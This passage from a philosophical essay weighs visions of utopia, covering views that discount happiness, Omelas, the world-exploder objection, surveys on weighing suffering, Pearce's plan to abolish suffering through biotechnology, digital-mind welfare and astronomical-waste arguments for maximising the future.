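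Fehige (1998) reaches a similar view through an argument about desires. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, he argues that having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good, a view he calls antifrustrationism. This explains why Parfit's drug addict gains nothing from each dose, although he strongly wants it. If the same is true of all preferences, the value of a world depends only on how much frustration it contains.

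Critics have objected that one perfectly satisfied year would then be as good as a perfectly satisfied century, and better than a century with a single unmet wish. Teo Ajantaival answers that these comparisons ignore a life's effects on other people. Someone who lives for a hundred years can do a great deal for others, so her life may be much more valuable than the perfect year.

Ajantaival groups antifrustrationism with other minimalist axiologies, on which an outcome is better only when it contains less of something bad, such as pain, craving, frustration or unmet need. He argues that health, friendship and autonomy still matter on these views because they prevent so much of what is bad. This defence works well in the present world but poorly in utopia, because the more problems a society has solved, the fewer remain for anyone to help with. In a world with no suffering to relieve or prevent,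 no life would have positive value.

Simon Knutsson ignores happiness for a different reason. In *The world destruction argument* (2019), he denies that positive wellbeing exists. When he examines his own experiences, he finds none he would call better than neutral, and even his major accomplishments brought mainly relief. He allows that people who disagree may just be labelling their experiences differently, and he isn't sure what more anyone can say. His report is candid, but it gives little reason for people who examine a happy afternoon and find it good to change their minds.

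Ord asks readers to imagine a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering. Something threatens to reduce its inhabitants to lives whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. If happiness has no value, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this. A supporter of this view could let happiness break ties, but Ord then supposes that one inhabitant will prick her thumb on a rose thorn, and the supporter would have to sacrifice everyone's joy to spare her. Fehige can partly answer this objection, because people who remember their old lives and want them back have frustrated preferences, but his answer fails if the inhabitants' wants shrink along with their pleasures.

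On these views, a utopia contains no suffering. It doesn't matter how joyful or how large it is, so an empty world would be just as good.

### Contentment as the best state

In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor proposes that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need for something in her present experience to be different, such as a thirst, an itch or a longing to be elsewhere. A stronger craving makes the moment worse. Gloor draws on Buddhist and Epicurean thought, in which tranquillity is among the best states a person can reach.

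Gloor's main example is a man lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. The man learns that he could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of his life if he first walked through the cold for a minute. Afterwards he would forget all about it. He might go if one of his goals is to have a lot of pleasure, or if he starts to crave it. But if he is perfectly content, Gloor sees nothing wrong with him staying in bed.

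Gloor also mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but are not bothered by it. If there is no moral reason to relieve such pain, then ordinary pain may be bad because of the craving for it to stop.

The bed example shows that a contented man needn't be making a mistake if he stays where he is, but it leaves open whether two hours of ecstasy would have added something good to his life. A hedonist would say they would. Experiences such as holding one's newborn child are harder cases for Gloor. He replies that much of their appeal comes from their place in a person's life, and that the same feeling based on false memories would seem far less valuable. That is plausible for parenthood, but less so for music, which people can enjoy intensely even when it fulfills no life goal.

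A tranquilist utopia might be a quiet village whose inhabitants enjoy their meals and sleep well. Happiness machines would also have flawless experiences, but no better than those of the man in bed. Gloor counts unconscious states among the best too, since they also contain no craving, so he sees no intrinsic value in creating new happy beings. If he is right, the maximising vision loses most of its appeal.

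### Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is a useful test of all these views. A joyful city celebrates its summer festival while a neglected child sits locked in a cellar. The citizens know about the child, and they know that if anyone brought it out, cleaned it and fed it, the city's prosperity and delight would end at once. Most come to accept this, but a few leave the city and never return.

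Suppose Omelas has 10,000 citizens with wellbeing of 50 each and one child at −1,000. The total is 500,000 − 1,000 = 499,000. If freeing the child would leave everyone, including the child, in a modest city at a level of 10, the total would be about 100,000. On the total view, Omelas is much better. Giving suffering three times its usual weight lowers Omelas's score only to 497,000. Suffering would need about 400 times its usual weight before the modest city ranked higher.

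The other views give different verdicts depending on what replaces Omelas. The table shows which outcome is better on each view, on the simplifying assumption that the citizens themselves don't suffer. (In the story, many are distressed when they first see the child.)

| View | Omelas or a modest city without suffering | Omelas or an ordinary city with widespread suffering | Omelas or no city |
|---|---|---|---|
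| Total view | Omelas | Omelas | Omelas |
| Suffering has three times the weight | Omelas | Omelas | Omelas |
| Some suffering can't be outweighed | Modest city | Depends on how many people there suffer as badly as the child | No city |
| Only suffering counts | Modest city | Omelas | No city |
| Antifrustrationism | Depends on whether the citizens still want what they lost | Omelas | No city |
| Tranquilism, counting only experiences | Modest city | Omelas | No city |

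The ordinary city seems closest to Le Guin's terms, since people who lose their prosperity will probably become ill, poor and afraid. In that case, someone who wants only to minimise suffering would keep the child in the cellar, so horror at Omelas does not support negative utilitarianism. Ord makes the same point about utopias built on the forced suffering of innocent people, which still seem wrong when they contain less suffering than the alternative. He thinks the problem is how closely the joys are connected to the suffering.

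A better explanation of the horror is that the citizens use the child, and that nobody may treat a person like that for other people's benefit. Those who walk away seem to believe something like this. Their leaving doesn't help the child, so it doesn't change how good the outcome is, but they no longer live off its misery.

Omelas fails the standard of the good-life vision because one of its inhabitants lives terribly. The ordinary city also fails it, and the standard alone doesn't settle which failure is worse.

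### The world-exploder

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart named Popper's principle and raised the objection that still dominates the subject. Smart imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people go on living, some of them will certainly suffer, so if the only duty is to minimise suffering, the ruler ought to use the weapon. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument against his own theory in 1955.

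Popper answered that he had never meant his principle as a criterion of right action. It was one of three rules of thumb for governments, not individuals. This reply defends Popper, but not anyone who does accept the criterion. Ord adds smaller cases, arguing that if lives contain more bad than good, as many negative utilitarians believe, then a painless murder benefits the victim, and the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saves the fewest lives.

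Knutsson replies that supporters of the total view face a parallel problem. He imagines two paradises. In one, everyone is happy but some mild suffering remains, and a negative utilitarian would have to kill everybody painlessly to prevent it. In the other, nobody suffers, but a utilitarian who accepts the total view would have to kill everybody and replace them if the replacements' total wellbeing would be even slightly greater. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a similar argument in 1984, but critics of negative utilitarianism have mostly ignored it.

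Knutsson finds killing to increase happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering, because people usually accept killing more readily when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal. He also considers whether either theory would recommend killing everyone in practice. If all humans died, wild animals would keep suffering with nobody left to help them, and an AGI that wiped out humanity might create far more beings who could suffer. But Smart's ruler doesn't face these uncertainties, and Knutsson agrees that a theory can imply that killing everyone would be right even if its followers would do best to train themselves never to kill.

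His argument only compares the two kinds of utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections have little force in choosing between them, though he offers new ones, which Vinding disputes. The comparison matters here because the rival vision of utopia is often a maximising one. A maximiser who would replace humanity with more efficient producers of value can't easily object that negative utilitarians are willing to destroy the world, but someone who thinks killing innocent people is wrong whatever the outcome can object to both.

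Negative utilitarians can adopt that limit too. According to the website Socrethics, philosophers who see that the theory could lead to totalitarianism add human rights as a constraint on any attempt to improve the world. The ruler then has no right to use the weapon. But a ban on killing doesn't explain why the ruler should deflect an asteroid that is about to end humanity painlessly. For that, the theory also needs a duty to rescue people or a reason to respect their wish to live.

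Pluralist versions provide such reasons. Gloor denies that his account of experience is a complete morality. He thinks that existing people's goals may count for their own sake, or because people with different values need to cooperate, and that these goals can override the sense in which an empty world would be better. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by replacing suffering with the frustration of needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. On views that give weight to people's plans and their wish to live, a society would have strong reasons to protect its existing people and relieve their pain, but would not need to worry about whether its population ever grew. These views therefore fit fairly well with the good-life vision.

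### How much happiness people ask for

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested how members of the public weigh suffering. One experiment split 474 Americans into two groups. The first considered a world of 1,000 people in which some constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and its average answer was 75%.

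People may simply think that torture is more intense than falling in love, so in a second experiment the researchers gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with mild states at −1 and +1. The last column below shows the break-even share for someone who took the numbers literally and weighed happiness and suffering equally.

| People in the imagined world | Average share of happy people required | Break-even share with equal weights |
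|---|---|---|
| Extreme bliss and extreme suffering | 72% | 50% |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme bliss and mild suffering | 62% | 1% |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 50% |

These answers don't fit a fixed ratio between the weights of suffering and happiness. Respondents asked for fewer happy people than equal weighting would require when happiness was mild and suffering extreme, but far more when happiness was extreme and suffering mild. They may have wanted a clear majority to be happy, and then adjusted that share for intensity. The popular summary that suffering counts three times as much as happiness is therefore overstated.

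In the most careful experiment, 278 people were told that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people experiencing them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average share of happiness that participants required was still about 61%, or one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%, which means that many people give the two equal weight. Those who asked for more gave suffering extra weight even within a single life, where the person living it would not. Ord criticizes this position in his argument about trade-offs.

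The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state. Participants judged that adding someone in bliss improved the world about as much as adding someone in misery worsened it. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in this result because he expects such judgements to depend on which other populations people could choose.

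People refuse much more strongly when asked whether they would cause suffering. In a pilot study from 2001, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their mind. Fourteen people are too few to support a general claim, but the contrast fits Omelas, where thousands of citizens are happy and one child is miserable. That ratio is far above three to one, yet people may still refuse to lock the child in the cellar themselves.

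The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* collects more evidence of this kind. In a pilot study of 172 people by Caviola's team, participants wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. In another small survey, about 45% of 99 people said they wouldn't accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. They were considering this trade for themselves, so concern about using others can't explain the refusals, though fear of the pain might.

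Caviola's team also asked people to compare civilisations of different sizes, each with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. On average, people preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but they preferred one of a billion to one of 10 billion. For unhappy civilisations they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Some participants may have worried about overpopulation despite being told there were enough resources. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, far fewer than the hundred billion in the common-sense utopia.

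## Removing suffering by changing biology and designing minds

The people in these surveys had to say how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. David Pearce thinks biotechnology could eventually make that trade-off unnecessary. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed rewriting the genes of all sentient life so that no creature ever feels worse than neutral, which he calls the abolitionist project. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but in the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he says that people with many different moral and religious views could support the project. He also says that a life without pain should be no more controversial than surgery without pain.

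### Warnings that don't hurt

Pearce doesn't want to replace pain with uniform ecstasy, because pain warns people of harm. EA Forum's *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for the alternative, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". Everything a person felt would be pleasant, but some states would be much more pleasant than others. A cook who touched a hot pan would suddenly feel less pleasure, and she would pull her hand away to feel better.

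A standard result about learning from rewards supports the idea. Suppose an agent receives a reward *r* at each moment and tries to maximise *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A burn gives −1, an ordinary moment 0 and a treat +1. If a designer adds 2 to every reward, so that the scale runs from 1 to 3, the total for every course of action rises by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9. The best course of action stays the same, and the agent learns it from the differences between rewards alone. The result no longer holds exactly if the agent's choices affect how long it lives, but then the extra points reward a longer life and should make the agent more careful.

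But animals may not work like this. A Hacker News commenter on *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (2020) suggests that people who felt only varying degrees of pleasure might seek out the lower states to enjoy feeling better afterward. This could happen if people respond to changes in how good they feel as well as to how good they feel at the time. For example, a child might hold her hand near a flame to enjoy taking it away.

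A warning also has to make people act. In *Why Bugs are Probably Conscious*, the blogger derekjames points to drivers who can explain why a dashboard warning light matters and still ignore it. The surgeon Paul Brand met the same problem. He worked with leprosy patients in India and, according to Christianity Today, concluded that most of their ulcers, blindness and missing fingers came from a loss of sensation. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), Brand described his team's attempt to build a substitute for pain, using pressure sensors that set off a light or a buzzer. Patients ignored these signals. When the team tried electric shocks instead, patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to finish a job.

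The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a warning might have to hurt so that a clever mind can't talk itself out of it. Many systems learn quickly from convenient measures and slowly from real results. A company's managers may judge themselves by the number of daily users, but the company will go bankrupt if it never makes a profit. Pain could check a mind in a similar way.

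Brand's experience counts more against neutral alarms than against Pearce's proposal, because a buzzer takes nothing away from the person who hears it, whereas Pearce's cook would lose pleasure she badly wanted back. But the loss would have to be large and sudden to make her stop what she was doing at once, and nobody knows whether such a drop from ecstasy to mild contentment would still feel pleasant. On Gloor's account, a gradient that works by making people crave a change would be slightly bad even if every state on it felt pleasant.

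### The woman with the FAAH-OUT deletion

Pearce's favourite example of a happy temperament is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66, she took only paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had needed no more than that for most of her recovery from a hip replacement a year earlier. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow".

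She scored 0 on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic.

The researchers traced her condition to a combination of two inherited genetic changes. Both affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is the loss of about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. She had about 70% more anandamide in her blood than four people the team compared her with, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and is only partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter, who lack the deletion, seem to feel pain normally.

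*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how the deletion has its effect. The deletion removes a stretch of DNA that boosts FAAH, and it also reduces an RNA molecule that seems to stop the cell from switching FAAH off. When the team made the same deletion in human kidney cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. In skin cells from the woman, 797 genes were more active than in those of four healthy women, and 348 were less active. One of the more active genes makes a protein linked to better mood.

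Her life shows some of the drawbacks. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning, and she felt no pain when she broke her wrist or when arthritis badly damaged her hip and thumb. She also forgets words mid-sentence and loses her keys, which fits animal studies in which blocking FAAH impaired short-term memory. Her wounds heal quickly, though, which may have limited the harm.

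Pearce sees her as evidence that someone can live to old age with very little suffering and still love a husband and two children. But she is one person, and a cheerful disposition can have many causes. She also lacks the signalling system he proposes, since her pain is mostly missing and no pleasant signal has replaced it.

### People born unable to feel pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is usually far more dangerous. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated fractures, self-inflicted wounds, ruined joints and generally shorter lives. The form it focuses on also prevents sweating and can impair intelligence, so not all of the harm comes from the absence of pain.

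Changes in the gene SCN9A allow a cleaner comparison because they leave most other functions intact. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers at six months without distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot but didn't complain, so her doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and took weeks to find the fracture. By the time she was five, her family had taught her to stop biting her fingers. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man of 42 who had repeated fractures from the age of ten, burned his fingers on cigarettes, and had joints that gave way in his thirties.

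The girl's parents could partly make up for her lack of pain by explaining dangers to her, but they would have to supervise her and she would have to understand. An AI that monitored her body might do better, since it could notice a fracture at once. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues found one device, from 2019, that warns people of extreme temperatures, but no further research on it. Such devices would also have to get people to heed their alarms, which Brand failed to do.

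Removing bodily pain doesn't remove suffering. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people who could not feel physical pain but had the full range of emotions, including painful ones. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* reports a 37-year-old woman who had never felt ordinary pain but began to feel pain caused by nerve damage after giving birth. Pearce would therefore have to change mood as well as pain, and the biology of mood is much more complex.

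### What medicine can change today

Drug companies have tried for over twenty years to copy the effect of low FAAH, but according to Mikaeili and colleagues, none of their drugs has reached patients. In one trial, a drug caused a fatal brain reaction, which later research attributed to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved a different kind of painkiller, suzetrigine, in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. The drug is useful progress but a long way from abolishing pain. It blocks a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals, a close relative of the channel that people with SCN9A changes lack. Its makers tested it on about a thousand patients after abdominal surgery and another thousand after bunion surgery. Averaged over 48 hours, on a scale from 0 to 10, it reduced pain by about 1 point more than a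 placebo after abdominal surgery and 0.6 points more after bunion surgery. It was no better overall than a common combination of an opioid and paracetamol, though it doesn't carry the opioid's risk of addiction. In a smaller trial on sciatica, pain fell by about 2 points with both the drug and the placebo.

For mood, Pearce relies on the idea of a hedonic set point, the level of happiness a person tends to return to after good or bad events. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal ones to estimate how much of the variation in wellbeing between people is genetic. A 2015 meta-analysis by Meike Bartels put the heritability of wellbeing at about 36%. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen (1996) had estimated about 80% for the part that stays stable over time. Neither figure limits how much circumstances could change average wellbeing, and set points can move. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005)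 followed Germans for 17 years and found that about a quarter ended with a significantly different level of life satisfaction.

The genetic influence on wellbeing seems to consist of many tiny effects. In 2016 Aysu Okbay and colleagues searched the DNA of almost 300,000 people and found only three places in the genome reliably linked to wellbeing. A score that combined all the variants they measured explained about 1% of the differences in wellbeing between people.

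That limits what parents could achieve by choosing among embryos created by IVF. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is roughly

gain = *i* × √(*R*²/2) standard deviations,

where *R*² is the share of differences that the score explains, and *i* depends on the number of embryos (about 1.16 for five). The formula halves *R*² because siblings vary less than strangers. With *R*² at 1%, the gain is 0.08 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a ten-point satisfaction scale if the standard deviation is 2. Even a score that captured the whole 36% would add only about one point. Both figures assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth and that the score works as well within families as between them.

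Gene editing could in principle do more, because it isn't restricted to the variants the parents already have. The first approved treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related disorder, edits blood cells outside the body. Editing thousands of variants that each slightly affect mood is far beyond present methods. The FAAH-OUT deletion is a more realistic target, since one change has a large effect. But doctors can't remove brain cells, edit them and return them as they do with blood cells, and nobody knows whether an adult would respond like a woman who has had the deletion since conception. Pearce himself thinks routine gene therapy for mood is decades away at best.

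### Wild animals

Human beings are a small part of Pearce's project. He wants to end factory farming, probably with the help of cultured meat, and then to change nature. Most wild animals die young. In a stable population, on average only two offspring per pair survive to breed, so if a fish lays a million eggs, nearly all of the young that hatch soon starve or are eaten. If these young animals can suffer, wild nature may contain much more suffering than human society.

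In 1995 Pearce expected humans to end their own suffering first, then that of large land animals, then small ones, and finally sea creatures. He still thinks this order is the most likely, and that an obscure marine invertebrate may have the last unpleasant experience a few centuries from now. But he admits he didn't foresee gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it makes them somewhat less likely to survive. With gene drives, fast-breeding sea creatures might be the first to stop suffering and humans the last.

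The evidence from human patients suggests that this could be dangerous for animals. A young vole can't be taught not to chew its own paws, and a mouse without anxiety is easy prey. If people removed the predators too, the mice would multiply until they starved, unless something limited their fertility. Pearce accepts this and wants to control fertility and end predation as well, which means managing whole ecosystems indefinitely. He suggests testing the idea in enclosed artificial habitats, but says these pilot studies are still wholly theoretical. Smaller measures already exist, such as bait that vaccinates foxes against rabies and contraceptives for wild horses. A society that wanted animals to suffer very little, as in the common-sense utopia, could expand these while it learned whether anything more ambitious was safe.

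### Digital minds

Designers of digital minds can choose how a mind works before it exists, which nobody can do with animals. If the mind can feel, their choices may determine what it feels, even if they never consider its feelings. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) imagines people using conscious systems to simulate mental illness, making them work without rest, or abusing them for amusement. It also warns that people might cause suffering without knowing it, since an AI's suffering might not look like ours.

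Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, ask whether designers could keep the practical benefits of consciousness and leave out the suffering. They concede that nobody has a comprehensive theory of what conscious suffering is. Without one, the arithmetic that supports gradients of bliss is little help. A programmer could easily add 2 to every reward, but there is no reason to assume that zero on a reward scale is where pleasure turns into pain. And if the system behaves the same after the change, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether its feelings are different.

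A safer policy might be to build only machines that feel nothing. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) calls for the whole field to adopt designs that avoid consciousness. The paper argues that any advanced society would want some such machines anyway, to do jobs too dull or unpleasant to give to a conscious being. Building only these machines would prevent all AI suffering, but only if engineers could tell which designs are free of consciousness. It would also rule out happy digital minds, which would be an enormous loss on the total view but no loss if happiness has no value of its own.

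Pearce thinks ordinary computers already meet this standard. His reason is the binding problem, the question of how billions of separate nerve cells produce one unified experience, such as seeing a red ball and hearing it bounce at the same moment. He thinks classical physics can't explain this and that the brain does it through quantum superposition, in which many parts form a single state. A digital computer works only because its parts stay separate. He argues that even if each 1 and 0 were a speck of experience, running a program wouldn't combine them into a mind.

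Pearce calls this a minority view and says that sensitive measurements of quantum interference in the nervous system could test it. Most physicists and neuroscientists expect superpositions in a warm, wet brain to break down much too quickly to matter. Many philosophers also think that a system with the right organisation would have experiences whatever it was made of. Pearce agrees that if these philosophers are right, digital minds could feel pleasure and pain, and his project would have to change completely.

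### Grief, guilt and compassion

Suppose a man's wife dies, and he feels only slightly less blissful than the day before. Many people would think something had gone wrong with him. Grief seems a fitting response to the death of someone you love, as guilt is to betraying a friend.

Pearce replies that raising people's set points would not change their values or relationships. The widower could still miss his wife, speak at her funeral and find that nothing delights him as it used to. A guilty man could recognise what he had done and make amends because he cared about his friend. This preserves most of what grief and guilt do for other people. But it doesn't fully answer the objection if pain is part of what makes grief fitting, since someone whose grief is still pleasant overall doesn't seem to be treating the death as terrible. A hedonist would deny that this matters. Someone who disagrees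 with the hedonist could still support most of the project, because Pearce's stated aim is to end involuntary suffering, and a widower could be allowed to choose a period of painful grief.

It is also hard to say who would judge what is fitting, because no temperament is neutral. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) observes that people of average mood think very cheerful people see the world too favourably, while very cheerful people find everyone else unreasonably gloomy. Depressed people may think both groups are deluded.

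A related worry is that people who never suffered would lose their compassion. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared people born unable to feel pain with a control group. The patients knew as well as the control group which situations are painful, and were about as good at recognising pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they rated the pain lower and felt less distress. Patients with more emotional empathy rated it higher. In a 2009 brain-imaging study summarised by the British Psychological Society, such patients seemed to make up for the missing sensation by imagining the other person's point of view.

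So compassion doesn't require bodily pain. But these patients could still be sad or frightened, and nobody has studied people who have never suffered in any way. A lack of compassion would do less harm in a world without suffering, and would be most dangerous during the transition to one. If people abolished their own suffering first, as Pearce expects, they would then have to decide how much effort to spend on helping fish and insects, whose faces people can't read.

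### Consent and control

Future people can't consent to the genes that others choose for them, but nobody consents to a natural tendency to depression either, and parents who decline to prevent one are also making a choice for their child. The lack of consent therefore doesn't make altering an embryo always wrong. The worry about built-in contentment remains, because a child designed to have a high baseline mood would probably approve of it, just as a servant designed to love serving would approve of his design. The cases differ if the child can still form her own goals, criticise her society and want something else. A change that raised her mood by dulling those abilities would be open to the same objection as the servant's design.

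Pearce's own plans go further than this defence allows. He wants genetic safeguards that would make suffering physically impossible forever, which would take the decision away from every later generation. He notes that genes for suffering will persist unless all parents accept editing, and says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". These views are hard to reconcile with his assurance that nobody has to sign up for someone else's paradise. A society could offer the treatments to anyone who wants them without adopting Pearce's aims, but some suffering would then continue.

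Whoever controls the treatment might also control the people who use it. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state hands out the drug soma to keep citizens content and obedient. One reply is that happiness needn't make people docile. According to rank theory, low mood evolved partly as a way of giving in to stronger rivals, so people in better spirits might be harder to dominate. But a government can also learn from people's anger and misery that something is wrong, and people can put up with a bad situation for a long time if they don't resent it, as Nussbaum's women in Andhra Pradesh did.

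The form of the treatment also affects how much freedom people keep. A company that sold a daily mood drug could raise the price or threaten to stop supplying it, and customers who had forgotten how sadness feels might pay almost anything. No company could withdraw an inherited change, but a person who regretted it might not be able to reverse it. People would have the most freedom with a treatment that lasts for years, that several suppliers can provide and that a doctor can undo. No such treatment yet exists for raising a healthy person's set point.

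## The case for the best possible future, and whether a good life for all falls short

People who favour the maximising vision argue that even a society that ended involuntary suffering and gave everyone on Earth a good life might have achieved only a tiny part of what was possible. Their main reason is the size of the universe.

### Lives lost to delay

Stars are already burning with nobody to use their energy, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives that energy could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have already outlined, computers around a single star could carry out about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain carries out perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

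10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at once. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would cost 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ a second. He has another figure for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. With ten billion biological people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

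The argument doesn't depend on hedonism, since Bostrom allows that the value of these lives might lie in relationships, character or the appreciation of beauty. It does assume that a good life counts just as much when many others are also doing well, and just as much when it comes later, though he thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. So someone who agrees with the good-life vision about what makes a life go well could still conclude that a society should create as many such lives as it can.

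Bostrom advises a utilitarian who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing to minimise existential risk rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available. Such a utilitarian should accept a delay that long to raise humanity's chance of ever settling the stars by one percentage point.

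### Hedonium

Human lives are probably not the most efficient way to produce wellbeing. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman considered computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, which he called hedonium. He called the equivalent for pain dolorium. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on either, a hedonist could ignore every human and animal life in the galaxy and still get the total roughly right:

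net pleasure ≈ *H* × (energy spent on hedonium) − *D* × (energy spent on dolorium),

where *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain that a unit of energy yields. Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. In animals, the worst pain may well be stronger than the best pleasure, because a fatal injury costs an animal far more offspring than one act of mating gains it. An engineer wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. A future with somewhat more hedonium than dolorium would then be good on balance, and Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could bring that about.

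Shulman's equality is a guess from symmetry, and critics have given several reasons to doubt it. A commenter on the post argued that pain should be easier to produce because a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage, but artificial minds needn't have that link. Knutsson objects that Shulman leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for pain even if pain and pleasure required the same energy. The Center for Reducing Suffering says there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. In that case, *H* would be zero and hedonium would be worthless, but dolorium would still be terrible.

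Another commenter doubted that anyone would produce much of either, since settlers who spent their energy on expanding would outcompete those who spent it on bliss. None of these objections affects Bostrom's argument, which works just as well for minds with friends and projects.

### How much better one life could be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a single life could also be far better than life in a repaired version of today's world. Writers who describe a utopia in detail usually keep people much as they are and remove their problems. He compares this to a great ape wondering whether to become human and looking forward to all the bananas.

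Carlsmith's evidence is what people experience at their best moments. Falling in love, or being overwhelmed by a piece of music, can show someone that life can be better in some respect than she had ever known, even if the moment fades quickly and is hard to remember properly. He thinks such moments are nowhere near the limit of how good life can be. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at no more than some hundreds of metres a second, both far below what physics allows. If small changes in brain chemistry make the difference between misery and joy, much larger changes might open up experiences that nobody has come close to having.

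The first part of this is hard to deny. The second is plausible but less certain, because a larger and faster mind needn't be a happier one, and it isn't obvious that people enjoy life more than dogs do. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are too limited for people to care about anything much deeper than what they have now. The surveys by Hornsey's team may support that, since most people chose ideals well below the maximum, but the participants could only judge what they could imagine.

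Carlsmith's argument is a good reason not to define a good life by the standards of a healthy and contented person today. It gives less support to the maximising vision, because a society could offer greater capacities to everyone who wanted them without leaving the solar system.

### Measuring a future by gambles

To claim that a pleasant future is a tenth or a billionth as good as the best one, philosophers need a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, extend the comparison between a certain future and a fifty-fifty gamble into a complete method. They give near-term extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. For any other future *F*, they look for the probability *p* at which two options are equally good: getting *F* for certain, or taking a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and 1 − *p* of extinction. The value of *F* is then

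*v*(*F*) = *p*.

A future with a value above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is a eutopia.

The method works only if a person's ranking of uncertain prospects meets four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
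- **Continuity.** If A is better than B, A is still better after a small enough chance of some other outcome is mixed into either of them, however good or bad that outcome is.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better.

Many moral views meet these conditions, including some that forbid using wrongful means to bring about the best outcome. People who believe that no amount of happiness can outweigh agony reject continuity, so the scale doesn't cover their view.

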